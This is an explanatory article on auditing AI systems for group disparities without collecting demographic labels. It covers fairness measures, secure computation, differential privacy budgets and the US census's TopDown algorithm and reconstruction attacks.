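# Measuring Group Disparities in AI Systems with Differential Privacy and Secure Computation

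## What a subgroup failure is, and what "without collecting demographics" can mean

An AI system has a subgroup failure when its error rate or outcomes are materially worse for one group of people than for others. For example, a face search may return more false matches for Black women than for white men. To measure such a gap, someone has to match each person's result with a group label, which records that person's demographic group. Companies and auditors often lack these labels, and many people would prefer that they not acquire them.

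National statistical agencies have long published figures about groups while keeping individual answers secret. Two of their methods are differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to published figures, and secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Researchers and a few companies now apply both to AI systems, hoping that an evaluator with no demographic records can still find out which groups a system fails. Whether that is possible depends partly on what "without collecting demographics" means, since people use the phrase for quite different arrangements.

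### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a system serves 10,400 people. Group A has 10,000 members, and the system makes errors on 500 of them, or 5%. Group B has 400 members, and the system makes errors on 32 of them, or 8%. The overall error rate is 532 out of 10,400, about 5.1%, and an operator who sees only that number has no reason to look further. Group B makes up less than 4% of the users, so an extra percentage point in its error rate raises the overall rate by only 0.04 points. Even if the system failed half of group B, the overall rate would be only 6.7%.

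Headline figures can also mislead because they measure a different kind of error from the one that matters. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. In 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were in the test database, the right photograph came first 3,510 times, or 99.9% of the time. The laboratory then searched for people who were not in the database, counting any candidate above a similarity score of 0.8 as a false match. False matches occurred in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The 5.5% combines rates of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

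The laboratory could measure these differences, and how they changed with the score setting, because its 401 volunteers had stated their own ethnicity and gender. At a stricter score of 0.9, the false matches disappeared, but the software now found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm. According to *Summary* (2025), the Home Office's own account of the test, police can run the new algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation.

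*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) calls systematically unequal results of this sort "disparate performance" and separates them from biased associations in a model's output. The number of possible subgroups grows exponentially as an evaluator combines characteristics, so nobody can check them all. How large a gap must be to count as a failure is also partly a judgement. The National Physical Laboratory accepts a system as equitable if the groups do not differ, or if the difference is not statistically significant or has no practical consequence for the person concerned.

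### Three measures and the table behind them

Suppose the system in the example selects people for job interviews, and the evaluator knows who was qualified. The 532 errors might then divide as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qualified, selected | 1,800 | 60 |
| Qualified, rejected (error) | 200 | 20 |
| Unqualified, selected (error) | 300 | 12 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 7,700 | 308 |
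| Total | 10,000 | 400 |

Write y for the truth (1 if the person is qualified) and ŷ for the system's decision (1 if it selects the person). Taking group B's rate minus group A's, the measures are:

- **Difference in error rates:** P(ŷ ≠ y | B) − P(ŷ ≠ y | A). This is 32/400 − 500/10,000, or 8% − 5% = 3 percentage points.
- **Difference in selection rates:** P(ŷ = 1 | B) − P(ŷ = 1 | A). This is 72/400 − 2,100/10,000, or 18% − 21% = −3 points. The measure ignores whether the selected people were qualified. Other names for it are statistical parity difference and demographic parity.
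- **Difference in true positive rates:** P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, B) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, A). This is 60/80 − 1,800/2,000, or 75% − 90% = −15 points.

The same system therefore looks mildly or badly unequal depending on the measure. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) sets out these conditions among others and works mainly with selection rates expressed as a ratio, which here is 18/21, or 0.86. A quarter of the qualified people in group B lose their interview, against a tenth in group A, which is a worse disparity than that ratio might suggest. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) also uses the average odds difference, the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Here it is −7.5 points, all of it due to the gap in true positive rates, because the system wrongly selects 3.75% of unqualified people in both groups. However, the true positive rate for group B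 is based on only 80 people, so one person more or less moves it by 1.25 points. Any noise an agency adds for privacy will be added to a very small count.

Different measures can even give opposite results for the same group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It classified 87% of all test images correctly, but only 83% of those from Black patients. It also found 60% of the enlarged hearts among Black patients, compared with 47% overall, while raising more false alarms. An evaluator measuring accuracy would therefore report a failure for Black patients, while one measuring missed disease would report an advantage.

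A true positive rate also requires knowing the right answer, which is often harder to obtain than the group label. Between 2012 and 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, used a simple algorithm to score students who received a grant for living away from their parents on the risk that they were not entitled to it. The score depended on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 298,882 students, but DUO had established whether the student was entitled to the grant for only 3,179 of them. The paper instead compares selection rates, which measure how often the algorithm rated students in each group as high risk.

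Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a Dutch non-profit's report on the same case, found that the algorithm rated students of non-European background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff picked them for a home visit 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that turned up no misuse. Algorithm Audit could not establish whether misuse was more common in one group, because DUO's random sample was too small. A gap in selection rates is still worth knowing about, especially under European law on indirect discrimination, but it does not necessarily mean a gap in error rates.

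All of these measures require counts of outcomes within each group, so separate totals for groups and outcomes are not enough. If an evaluator knows only that group B has 400 members and that the system made 532 errors, group B could account for anywhere from 0 to 400 of those errors, and its error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) treats this separation of group labels and outcomes as common, and gives a way to compute every joint table that fits the separate datasets. Other information that both datasets contain can narrow the range.

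The evaluator needs only the few totals in the crossed table, which is encouraging for private auditing. Zaccour and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which used only such tables to examine the Dutch tax administration's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances. The institute had no individual records and could not query the model, but its assessment still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

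### Who holds the labels, and why the others do not

The operator is the company or public body that runs the AI system and holds its outputs. The label holder has the group labels, and may be the person concerned, a trusted third party, a survey body or a statistical agency. The evaluator wants to know the disparity, and may be an internal team, an outside auditor or a regulator. One organisation can fill several of these roles. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at LinkedIn, where one team holds demographic information, the product teams hold the scores and outcomes, and the company has built an encrypted procedure to keep the two sets of data apart.

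Demographic labels are scarce. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, and they may well differ from the members who did not. In medicine, Bissoto and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than 4% of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration come with any information on race or ethnicity.

The explanation is partly legal, since European data protection law, for instance, restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health. Operators also fear what could happen to the data once they have them. Osoba and colleagues worry that somebody could identify individuals from supposedly aggregate results or use a fairness dataset to discriminate, and they note that these harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect. Those people also have reason to hesitate because, as Kilbertus and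 colleagues point out, handing over a sensitive attribute does not guarantee that a fair system will follow. Outside evaluators usually depend on whatever the operator agrees to release.

### Four meanings of "without collecting demographics"

The phrase covers at least four arrangements, which differ in who ever sees a person's true label.

| Arrangement | Who can read the true label | What reaches the evaluator |
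|---|---|---|
| Records held elsewhere | A label holder other than the evaluator | Totals by group |
| Secret shares | Only the person | The result of a joint calculation |
| Noise at the source | Only the person | Randomised labels, or totals of them |
| Inference | Nobody involved in the audit | An estimate from published statistics |

The DUO audit drew on demographic records held by another agency. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that until 2024 nobody had hard figures on students' backgrounds, and investigators had relied on surnames and assessments. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistical agency, already knew where the students and their parents were born, because the state had collected this information for other purposes. It supplied counts by group, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than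 ten people, so the auditors never held a label for any individual student.

*Blind Justice* proposes secret sharing. Each user splits the sensitive attribute into two random-looking pieces and sends one to the operator and the other to a regulator. Neither can learn anything from its own piece, but together they can calculate whether the model meets a fairness condition. The protection lasts as long as the two do not pool their pieces. Users must also be willing to enter their ethnicity or gender, and the cryptography may do little to reassure someone who distrusts both the operator and the regulator.

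With noise at the source, a person's device sometimes changes the label at random before sending it, so no single answer is reliable. The evaluator then corrects for the known amount of noise in the total. The nearest deployed case is probably Apple's IDs in Wallet, which lets residents of some US states add an identity document to their iPhone. According to *Eyes Off My Data*, a report by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Apple, users could choose to share demographic data for a check on bias. Apple analysed the data on individual devices, used differential privacy, and kept data for 90 days. The experts Partnership on AI consulted welcomed such assessments but thought privacy techniques alone do not deal with all the risks of demographic data, such as placing people in the wrong category.

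A system described as using "local differential privacy" may still collect demographics. LinkedIn randomises its members' survey answers before they enter the encrypted calculation, and calls this the local model. But the company already holds the true answers, so the noise does not hide them from LinkedIn. It protects respondents against inferences from repeated calculations.

Inference is the only one of the four arrangements that literally avoids collecting labels. The evaluator takes information the operator already has, typically surname and address, and uses published census tables to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which LinkedIn combines with its survey answers. Inference still depends on demographics collected earlier, since the census tables exist only because millions of people stated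 their race on a form. It also gives the evaluator a probability instead of the stated identity that the other methods start from.

Some researchers leave demographic groups out of the search altogether. Holstege and colleagues used a clustering program to group the DUO students by their characteristics and risk ratings. In one cluster of 35,042 students, DUO's algorithm had rated half as high risk, compared with 3% in the lowest cluster. The researchers needed the totals from Statistics Netherlands to estimate that 41% of this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% in the lowest. In the chest X-ray study, the same general approach found clusters with accuracy as low as 61%, and these mostly corresponded to the angle of the image or the presence of medical devices. Clustering is a good way to find people whom a system serves badly, but an evaluator needs labels or statistics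 from another source to determine whether those people are disproportionately Black, or migrants.

### Input privacy and output privacy

These arrangements involve two separate kinds of privacy. Input privacy means that no party to a calculation sees another party's data. In a guide for statistical offices, the United Nations (2023) gives the example of two countries that want to reconcile one's recorded exports with the other's recorded imports, but may not show each other individual transactions. Secure multiparty computation addresses this kind of problem. Output privacy means that the published result reveals little about any one person. The rounded counts from Statistics Netherlands are a simple attempt at it.

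Either protection can fail while the other holds. Suppose the operator and the label holder in the example run a perfectly encrypted calculation and find 32 errors among the 400 members of group B. One member then closes her account, and when they repeat the calculation they find 31 errors among 399. Neither party has seen the other's records, but anyone who sees both results and knows that she left can tell that the system had made an error about her. Conversely, an agency might hold every record in readable form but publish only figures too imprecise to expose anyone.

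Rounding to the nearest ten would have protected her, because both error counts would become 30. But it would also have lowered group B's apparent error rate from 8% to 7.5% and shrunk the gap with group A from 3 percentage points to 2.5. The protection also depends on luck. If the count had fallen from 35 to 34, the published number would have dropped from 40 to 30 and exposed her. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result.

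## Differential privacy: how noise protects a published count

A person who joins group B between two published counts is as exposed as the woman who left it. Suppose the error count rises from 31 in March to 32 in April, and a man knows that only his colleague joined in between, as the 400th member. If nobody else's outcome changed, he learns that the system made an error about her. If the system selects people for job interviews and he knows whether she got one, he can also work out whether she was qualified, because an error means that the system either rejected a qualified person or selected an unqualified one.

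Statisticians call this a differencing attack. It can also use two counts from the same date. If she is the only member of group B living in a small town, subtracting the error count for group B outside that town from the count for all of group B would expose her. Each count is harmless on its own, so an agency that checks its tables one at a time can easily miss the problem.

The danger grows with the number of figures published. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, describes an earlier result by Dinur and Nissim. If an attacker can ask how many people in any chosen subset have some trait, and the answers are too accurate, the attacker can rebuild almost the entire database, getting perhaps 0.01% of the entries wrong. To prevent this without limiting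 the questions, an agency would need to add noise that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of records. It can add much less noise if it limits the questions.

### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one additional person. Dwork and colleagues call such datasets neighbours. Let M be a method that turns a dataset into a published result, using some randomness along the way. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours in either order and every set S of possible results,

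Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Including the woman's data raises or lowers the probability of any result the agency might publish by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 1.11 when epsilon is 0.1 and 2.72 when epsilon is 1. If epsilon were zero, the probabilities would be the same with or without her data, but the result could not depend on anybody's data and would be useless.

The probabilities in the definition come only from the method's randomness. They don't depend on what an attacker knows, so the limit holds even if the man in the example knows the outcomes of all 399 other members. The limit also applies to every possible dataset and result, however unlikely.

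Rounding cannot meet this definition. When her record tips the rounded count from 30 to 40, a result of 40 is certain with her record and impossible without it, which no finite epsilon allows. Dwork and colleagues note that no fixed rule can meet the definition unless it publishes the same result for all data. Rounding is a form of coarsening, which the US Commerce Department has preferred since it banned noise from its statistics in June 2026, according to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*. Coarsening may still protect people in practice, but it doesn't provide this guarantee.

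### Working out how much noise to add

The amount of noise depends on the figure's sensitivity, which is the most the figure could change if one person were added or removed. A count of people has a sensitivity of 1, whether the group has 400 members or 10,000, because the woman adds either one error or none. A sum of incomes has a sensitivity as large as the highest income anyone could report.

The standard way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism. The agency draws a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has its peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides, and adds it to the true figure. The probability density of drawing y is

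h(y) = (1/2b) × e^(−|y|/b), where b = sensitivity/ε.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b. For group B's count of 32 at an epsilon of 1, b is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The published figure will fall between 29 and 35 95% of the time.

Suppose the draw is +2, so the agency publishes 34. The man knows the true count is either 31 or 32. The density at 34 is ½e⁻², or 0.068, if the truth is 32, and ½e⁻³, or 0.025, if it is 31. The first density is e times the second, the largest ratio that an epsilon of 1 allows. If he previously put the probability that the system had made an error about her at 50%, he should now put it at 73%. If the draw had been −2, the agency would have published 30, and the same reasoning would have led him to 27%, although the system did make an error about her.

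At an epsilon of 0.1, the scale b is 10 and the standard deviation is about 14. The agency will usually publish a count between 2 and 62, and the man's confidence can rise from 50% to at most 52.5%. The agency can announce both epsilon and the shape of the noise without weakening the privacy protection, which lets an evaluator calculate how far off the published count is likely to be.

### Why small groups lose more accuracy

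Noise with a standard deviation of 14 makes little difference to a count of 500 errors among 10,000 people but a large difference to a count of 32 among 400. The table gives the noise in percentage points of the error rate, assuming each group's size is public.

| | People | Errors | Error rate | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 0.014 points | 0.14 points |
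| Group B | 400 | 32 | 8% | 0.35 points | 3.5 points |
| Qualified members of group B | 80 | 20 | 25% | 1.8 points | 18 points |
| A group of 40 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 3.5 points | 35 points |

At an epsilon of 1, an evaluator could see both gaps between groups A and B, the 3-point gap in error rates and the 15-point gap in true positive rates. At 0.1, the noise is larger than either gap. If the size of a group is also confidential, the agency has to add noise to that too, which makes the rates even less accurate.

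When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), co-author Gary Howarth said that small groups "tend to stand out more", so an agency may need to add more noise to protect them. Differential privacy does not require extra noise for a simple count of a small group, because the count's sensitivity is 1 in every group. But an agency might well choose a smaller epsilon for people who are easy to recognise, which would make their figures even less accurate.

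It could also do the opposite, and use an epsilon of 0.1 for group A and 1 for group B. The noise would be 0.14 points for group A and 0.35 for group B, so an evaluator could see the gap clearly. However, group B's members would get weaker protection than everyone else, even though the study exists because the system may already be treating them worse.

### When one person accounts for several errors

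So far each person has had one outcome. Many AI systems judge the same person repeatedly, and an operator may count each wrong decision as a separate error. If one member of group B accounts for 12 of the 32 errors, noise that hides a single error will not hide whether she is in the data.

In the draft NIST guidelines, Near and Darais (2023) describe a coffee stand where one customer buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes sold in a month. Noise designed to protect single transactions would hide whether the stand sold 632 or 633, but someone who knew all the other purchases could still tell that this customer bought hundreds. Near and Darais call what the noise protects, whether one event or everything about one person, the unit of privacy, and they consider it in many ways more important than epsilon.

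An operator can avoid the problem by recording only whether the system ever made an error about each person. The operator can also cap the number of decisions it counts for each person, but the noise must then grow in proportion to the cap. With a cap of ten and an epsilon of 1, the standard deviation is about 14 again.

### How a privacy budget runs out

Repeated releases weaken the protection, even if the agency adds fresh noise each time. If the agency published group B's count a hundred times at an epsilon of 1, anyone could average the results, and the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.14. Dwork and colleagues prove that the epsilons of separate releases add up, a property called composition. The combined epsilon here would be 100, which gives almost no protection. Composition also applies when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the last answer, provided the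 agency stops answering once the sum reaches a preset limit, called the privacy budget.

The privacy budget seriously constrains monthly reporting. Twelve releases at an epsilon of 1 add up to 12 for anyone who is a member all year. To keep the annual total at 1, the agency would need an epsilon of one twelfth each month, which raises the noise's standard deviation from 1.4 to 17. The woman who joined in April uses her budget only from April onwards.

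Composition also applies across organisations. Dwork and colleagues imagine two hospitals that serve some of the same patients and each publish statistics at the same epsilon, without coordinating. A patient of both hospitals has a weaker guarantee, at twice that epsilon.

Counts for groups that do not overlap require a much smaller total epsilon. Each person belongs to either group A or group B, so adding someone changes only one of the two counts, and the pair has a sensitivity of 1. The agency can publish both counts at an epsilon of 1 each for a total of 1, and the total would still be 1 for two hundred groups that do not overlap.

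This is a reason to publish the whole table of decisions at once. The interview example has eight cells, since each person belongs to one of two groups, is qualified or not, and is selected or rejected. Each person appears in only one cell, so the agency can add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to all eight and use an epsilon of 1 for the whole table. An evaluator can then calculate error rates, selection rates and true positive rates from the same table. However, noise accumulates when the evaluator adds cells. Group B's error count is now the sum of two noisy cells, 20 and 12, so its noise has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.4.

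Everybody has an ethnicity, a sex and an age, so separate tables for each characteristic count the same people and each table uses part of the privacy budget. Three tables use three times as much as one, and ten tables at 0.1 each use up a budget of 1. The agency could cross all the characteristics in one large table and draw on the budget only once, but many of the cells would then contain only a handful of people, and the noise would be large relative to their counts.

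The protection a given epsilon provides depends on how neighbours are defined. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, distinguish between adding or removing a person and replacing one person's record with another. If an attacker already knows that the woman is in the eight-cell table and wants to know which cell she is in, the relevant change moves her from one cell to another. Two counts then change by 1 each, for a total change of 2, and the factor can reach e^(2ε). Two agencies that both announce an epsilon of 1 may therefore offer different levels of protection if they define neighbours differently.

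### Why later processing cannot undo the protection

Once the agency has published a noisy count, nobody can weaken the privacy guarantee by doing further calculations on it, as long as they do not go back to the original records. If 34 was at most e^ε times as likely with the woman's data as without them, the same limit applies to anything calculated from 34. An evaluator can round the count, divide it by 400 to get an error rate of 8.5%, or compare it with any other dataset. Better computers and later leaks from elsewhere do not change the limit on how much this release adds to what someone can learn about her.

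Removing names from records gives no such assurance. Near and Darais recall that in 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a dataset without names by matching gender, postal code and date of birth to the voter register. To prevent this, whoever released the medical data would have needed to anticipate what people could find in other sources.

Later processing can still make the figures less accurate, and this again affects small groups most. The Laplace mechanism sometimes produces negative counts, which an agency may be tempted to change to zero because they look absurd. For a group with 3 errors at an epsilon of 0.1, the published figure would then average 6.7, more than twice the true count. For group B's 32 errors, the same change adds only 0.2 on average. An evaluator who compared many small groups in such a table would conclude that the system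 serves them worse than it does. Leaving the negative counts in avoids this bias.

The guarantee also does not cover exact figures published from the same data. Suppose the agency adds noise to group B's count, but the operator has already announced that the system made 532 errors in total and 500 in group A. Anyone can subtract to get group B's exact count, 32. Near and Darais warn about combining noisy and exact releases in this way, and the mistake seems likely in an audit because operators often publish their overall accuracy before anyone asks about groups.

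### Which values of epsilon offer meaningful protection

There is no agreed way to choose epsilon. The table shows how several values affect someone's ability to learn from a single published count whether the system made an error about the woman. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for an epsilon of 1, and the other figures come from the same formula.

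| Epsilon | Odds can grow by a factor of | A belief of 50% can rise to | A belief of 1% can rise to | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 14 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 0.14 |

NIST's final guidelines offer only rough starting points for choosing epsilon. As Brännvall and colleagues summarise them, an epsilon of 0.1 generally gives strong protection and values below 1 are reasonable. Many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, but those near the top of this range do not always protect people meaningfully. The 2023 draft was somewhat more lenient, describing protection as strong in most cases at any value up to 1.

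Specialists disagree about higher values. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating artificial datasets, classes values up to 10 as reasonable and anything above that as weak or worthless. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) mentioned common values from 0.001 to 20. Five preferred 4 or less, while one accepted 20 for data with many variables.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how much people want to publish. If an epsilon of 10 is used on one count, rounding the noisy result to the nearest whole number gives the exact count more than 99% of the time. If the same epsilon is divided evenly among a hundred overlapping tables, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 14. An attacker who combined all hundred perfectly might still learn as much as the last row of the table allows, but that is much harder than reading a single number.

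Pathiraja and Reiter suggest starting from the risk instead. An agency first decides how much someone's participation may increase an adversary's odds of learning a sensitive fact about them, and then calculates epsilon from that limit. If the agency accepts at most a doubling, epsilon is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. If it accepts a fivefold increase, epsilon is about 0.8. The ½ comes from the e^(2ε) limit above. For a single count, changing the woman's outcome moves the figure by only 1, so a doubling would allow an epsilon of 0.69.

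Even an agency that accepts only a doubling, which means an epsilon of 0.69, could run one useful audit of groups A and B. The noise in group B's error rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with a gap of 3 points between the groups. Repeated audits and smaller groups are more difficult.

A stated epsilon may come with a second number, delta. Many agencies and companies use looser versions of differential privacy, in which privacy loss adds up more slowly over many releases. In the most common version, delta is a small probability that the limit fails. It must be very small because a method that picks one person at random out of n and publishes her entire record can satisfy the definition if delta is larger than 1/n. The value of epsilon also depends on the delta chosen. Near and Darais show that the same guarantee can translate into an epsilon of 1.45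 with a delta of 1 in 100, or 4.39 with a delta of 10⁻²⁰. An epsilon is hard to interpret without its delta and its unit of privacy.

### What differential privacy does not protect

Near and Darais write that differential privacy "does not prevent somebody from making inferences about you". In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an attacker knows that Alice smokes. A differentially private study finds that smoking is strongly linked to lung disease, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. The attacker would have concluded the same if Alice had stayed out of the study, so the guarantee has not failed.

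An audit has the same effect. If it finds that a system makes errors on 60% of a group, anyone who knows a woman belongs to that group can infer that the system has probably made an error about her. She cannot prevent this by withholding her data. Hiding the pattern would also hide the disparity the audit was meant to find.

The protection is weaker for larger sets of people. For a set of k people, the effective epsilon is k times the original, so a household of four has an effective epsilon of 4 if each member has an epsilon of 1. This matters if their outcomes are correlated, for instance because the system relies on their shared address. For all 400 members of group B together, the effective epsilon is too high to offer any practical protection. A landlord or employer can still treat the whole group differently because of a published error rate, and no epsilon would prevent this without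 making the figures useless.

The calculations above also assume the central form of differential privacy, in which a trusted organisation holds the true records and adds noise only to what it publishes. The noise does not protect those records from the organisation's staff or from hackers, and Near and Darais warn that a leak of the raw data would nullify the guarantee. People can instead add noise to their own answers before anyone collects them, but the totals are then much less accurate. In the central form, somebody has to match the group labels with the system's errors to get the count of 32 before adding noise to it. Either the operator gives its outputs to the label holder, the label holder gives its labels to the operator, or both give their data to someone else.

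## How the US census used differential privacy, and why it was told to stop

The US Census Bureau is a trusted holder that collects everyone's answers, and Title 13 of US law forbids it to publish anything that reveals what a particular person said. For the 2020 census it protected the answers with differential privacy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, told it to stop using differential privacy. The outcome matters to anyone who audits an AI system by inferring people's groups, because proxies such as BISG rely on the Bureau's neighbourhood figures.

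### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its published tables

The Bureau began withholding some tables for small areas in 1930, according to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*. From 1990 it also used swapping, which exchanges the locations of some households with those of similar households nearby. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) gives the example of a census block with one Asian American household. The Bureau could swap it with an otherwise identical household of another race in the next block. The town's totals would stay the same, but nobody could be sure which household the block's figures described.

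In 2010 the Bureau treated tables as far safer than individual records. It released records only as a 10% sample, and only for areas of at least 100,000 people. But it published more than 150 billion figures in tables, many of them for single blocks, and a block can have just one resident.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether the tables were safer. One of their examples is a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. One table shows exactly one man aged 67 to 69, another shows one white man in that age range, and a third shows no Hispanic residents. Anyone who knows a 68-year-old man living there can therefore work out that the census recorded him as white and non-Hispanic. For larger blocks, the researchers wrote the tables as equations and had software find a list of residents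 consistent with them. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

When ages were grouped into 38 ranges, only one list fitted the tables in 70% of inhabited blocks. These blocks, most of them small, contained 97 million people, or 31% of the population. An attacker could confirm that the list was unique without seeing any confidential data. More tables would make the attack stronger. Adding the last two of the 34 raised the number of people in these blocks by 14.3 million, to 97 million.

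The rebuilt records had no names, so the researchers matched them to files containing names, addresses, sex and dates of birth. One file came from commercial data sold around 2010, and only 37% of its usable records agreed with the census on where a person lived, their sex and their age range. The other file took those details from the census itself, to imitate an attacker with excellent information. The researchers focused mainly on people who were the only one of their sex and age range in their block, and whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common one. Between 60% and 95% of the inferences about these people were correct, depending on the attack. In the blocks with only one possible list, an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million of these people with 95% accuracy.

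Critics had already disputed the Bureau's earlier claim that an attacker with accurate outside data could reidentify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of lists fit the tables, and that each assigns different identities to the records. Others argued that the attack did no better than guessing.

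Abowd and colleagues answered the first objection by calculating how far any two lists could differ. They found no possible difference for the 97 million people, and a difference of at most 20.1% of records across the whole country. They answered the second by focusing on people who differ from their neighbours, for whom guessing the most common race in the block would always be wrong.

These replies are convincing for the 3.4 million, about 1% of the population, but they don't show that an attacker learned something new about all 97 million. In a block where everyone is white, an attacker may be able to infer a resident's race correctly without any reconstruction. The rebuilt list also reproduces the file after swapping, so an "exact" record does not always match a person's original answers. But the people at greatest risk were often members of local minorities, whom swapping was supposed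 to protect.

### How the TopDown algorithm worked

The Bureau replaced swapping with a system called TopDown. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes the version that protected the tables states use to draw voting districts. The Bureau kept each state's total population exact and added noise to the more detailed figures.

The system first counts people at six levels (the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks) by characteristics such as race, ethnicity and whether they are old enough to vote. It then adds to these counts random whole numbers from a bell-shaped distribution called the discrete Gaussian.

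A simpler system would add noise only to the block counts and sum them to get totals for larger areas. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains that the error would grow with the size of the area. Suppose a county has 2,500 blocks and the noise in each block's count has a standard deviation of 3. The noise in their sum would have a standard deviation of 150. If the Bureau uses part of the privacy budget to count the county directly, that standard deviation can be as small as 2.

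The Bureau then divided the budget among the six levels, since the system counts each person once at every level. It measured the budget in rho, the parameter of a looser version of differential privacy that suits Gaussian noise. It set rho at 2.56 for data on people, which is equivalent to an epsilon of 17.14 with a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. Data on housing units added an epsilon of 2.47, for a total of 19.61.

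If moving one person changes two counts in a table by 1 each, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√ρ. The table shows how the Bureau divided the budget for people and how much noise each count would contain if a level's whole share went to a single table.

| Level | Share of the budget | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nation | 2.5% | 3.9 |
| State | 35.1% | 1.1 |
| County | 10.9% | 1.9 |
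| Tract | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 1.1 |
| Block | 4.0% | 3.1 |

The actual noise was larger because the Bureau divided each level's share among several tables. A table that received a tenth of its level's share would have about 3.2 times as much noise as one that received the whole share.

The last step turns the noisy counts into a census that looks normal. Starting with the nation, software looks for non-negative whole numbers that are close to the noisy counts and agree with the figures the Bureau has kept exact. It then divides the national figures among the states, the state figures among the counties, and so on down to the blocks, so that the figures at each level add up to those at the level above. Finally, it creates an artificial record for each person and calculates the published tables from those records.

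An epsilon of 17.14 is very high. The mathematical guarantee allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 28 million, so it offers little reassurance on its own. The case for the Bureau's system rests more on tests. Abowd and colleagues report that the system defeats their reconstruction attack, while suppression and stronger swapping would either leave people exposed or damage the redistricting figures too much. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, rather than to provide a strong provable guarantee.

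How much protection is acceptable is both a political and a technical question. Hart (2026) complains in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Bureau staff long presented the choice of epsilon as a technical matter when it was a policy decision.

### The bias that the adjustment adds

The noise averages out to zero, but removing negative numbers pushes small counts upwards, as in the earlier example of a group with 3 errors. TopDown also makes the figures add up, so an increase in one place requires a decrease in another.

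Suppose a group has 200 members in a county of 100 blocks, with 20 in each of ten blocks and none in the other 90. The agency adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every block's count, which makes the count negative in nearly half of the blocks with no members. It then finds the non-negative numbers that add up to 200 and have the smallest total squared difference from the noisy counts. On average, each of the 90 blocks with no members ends up with 0.3, and each of the group's ten blocks falls from 20 to 17.3. The county total is right, but the group looks more scattered than it is. An evaluator who combined the ten blocks to get a more reliable figure would still find about 173 people instead of 200.

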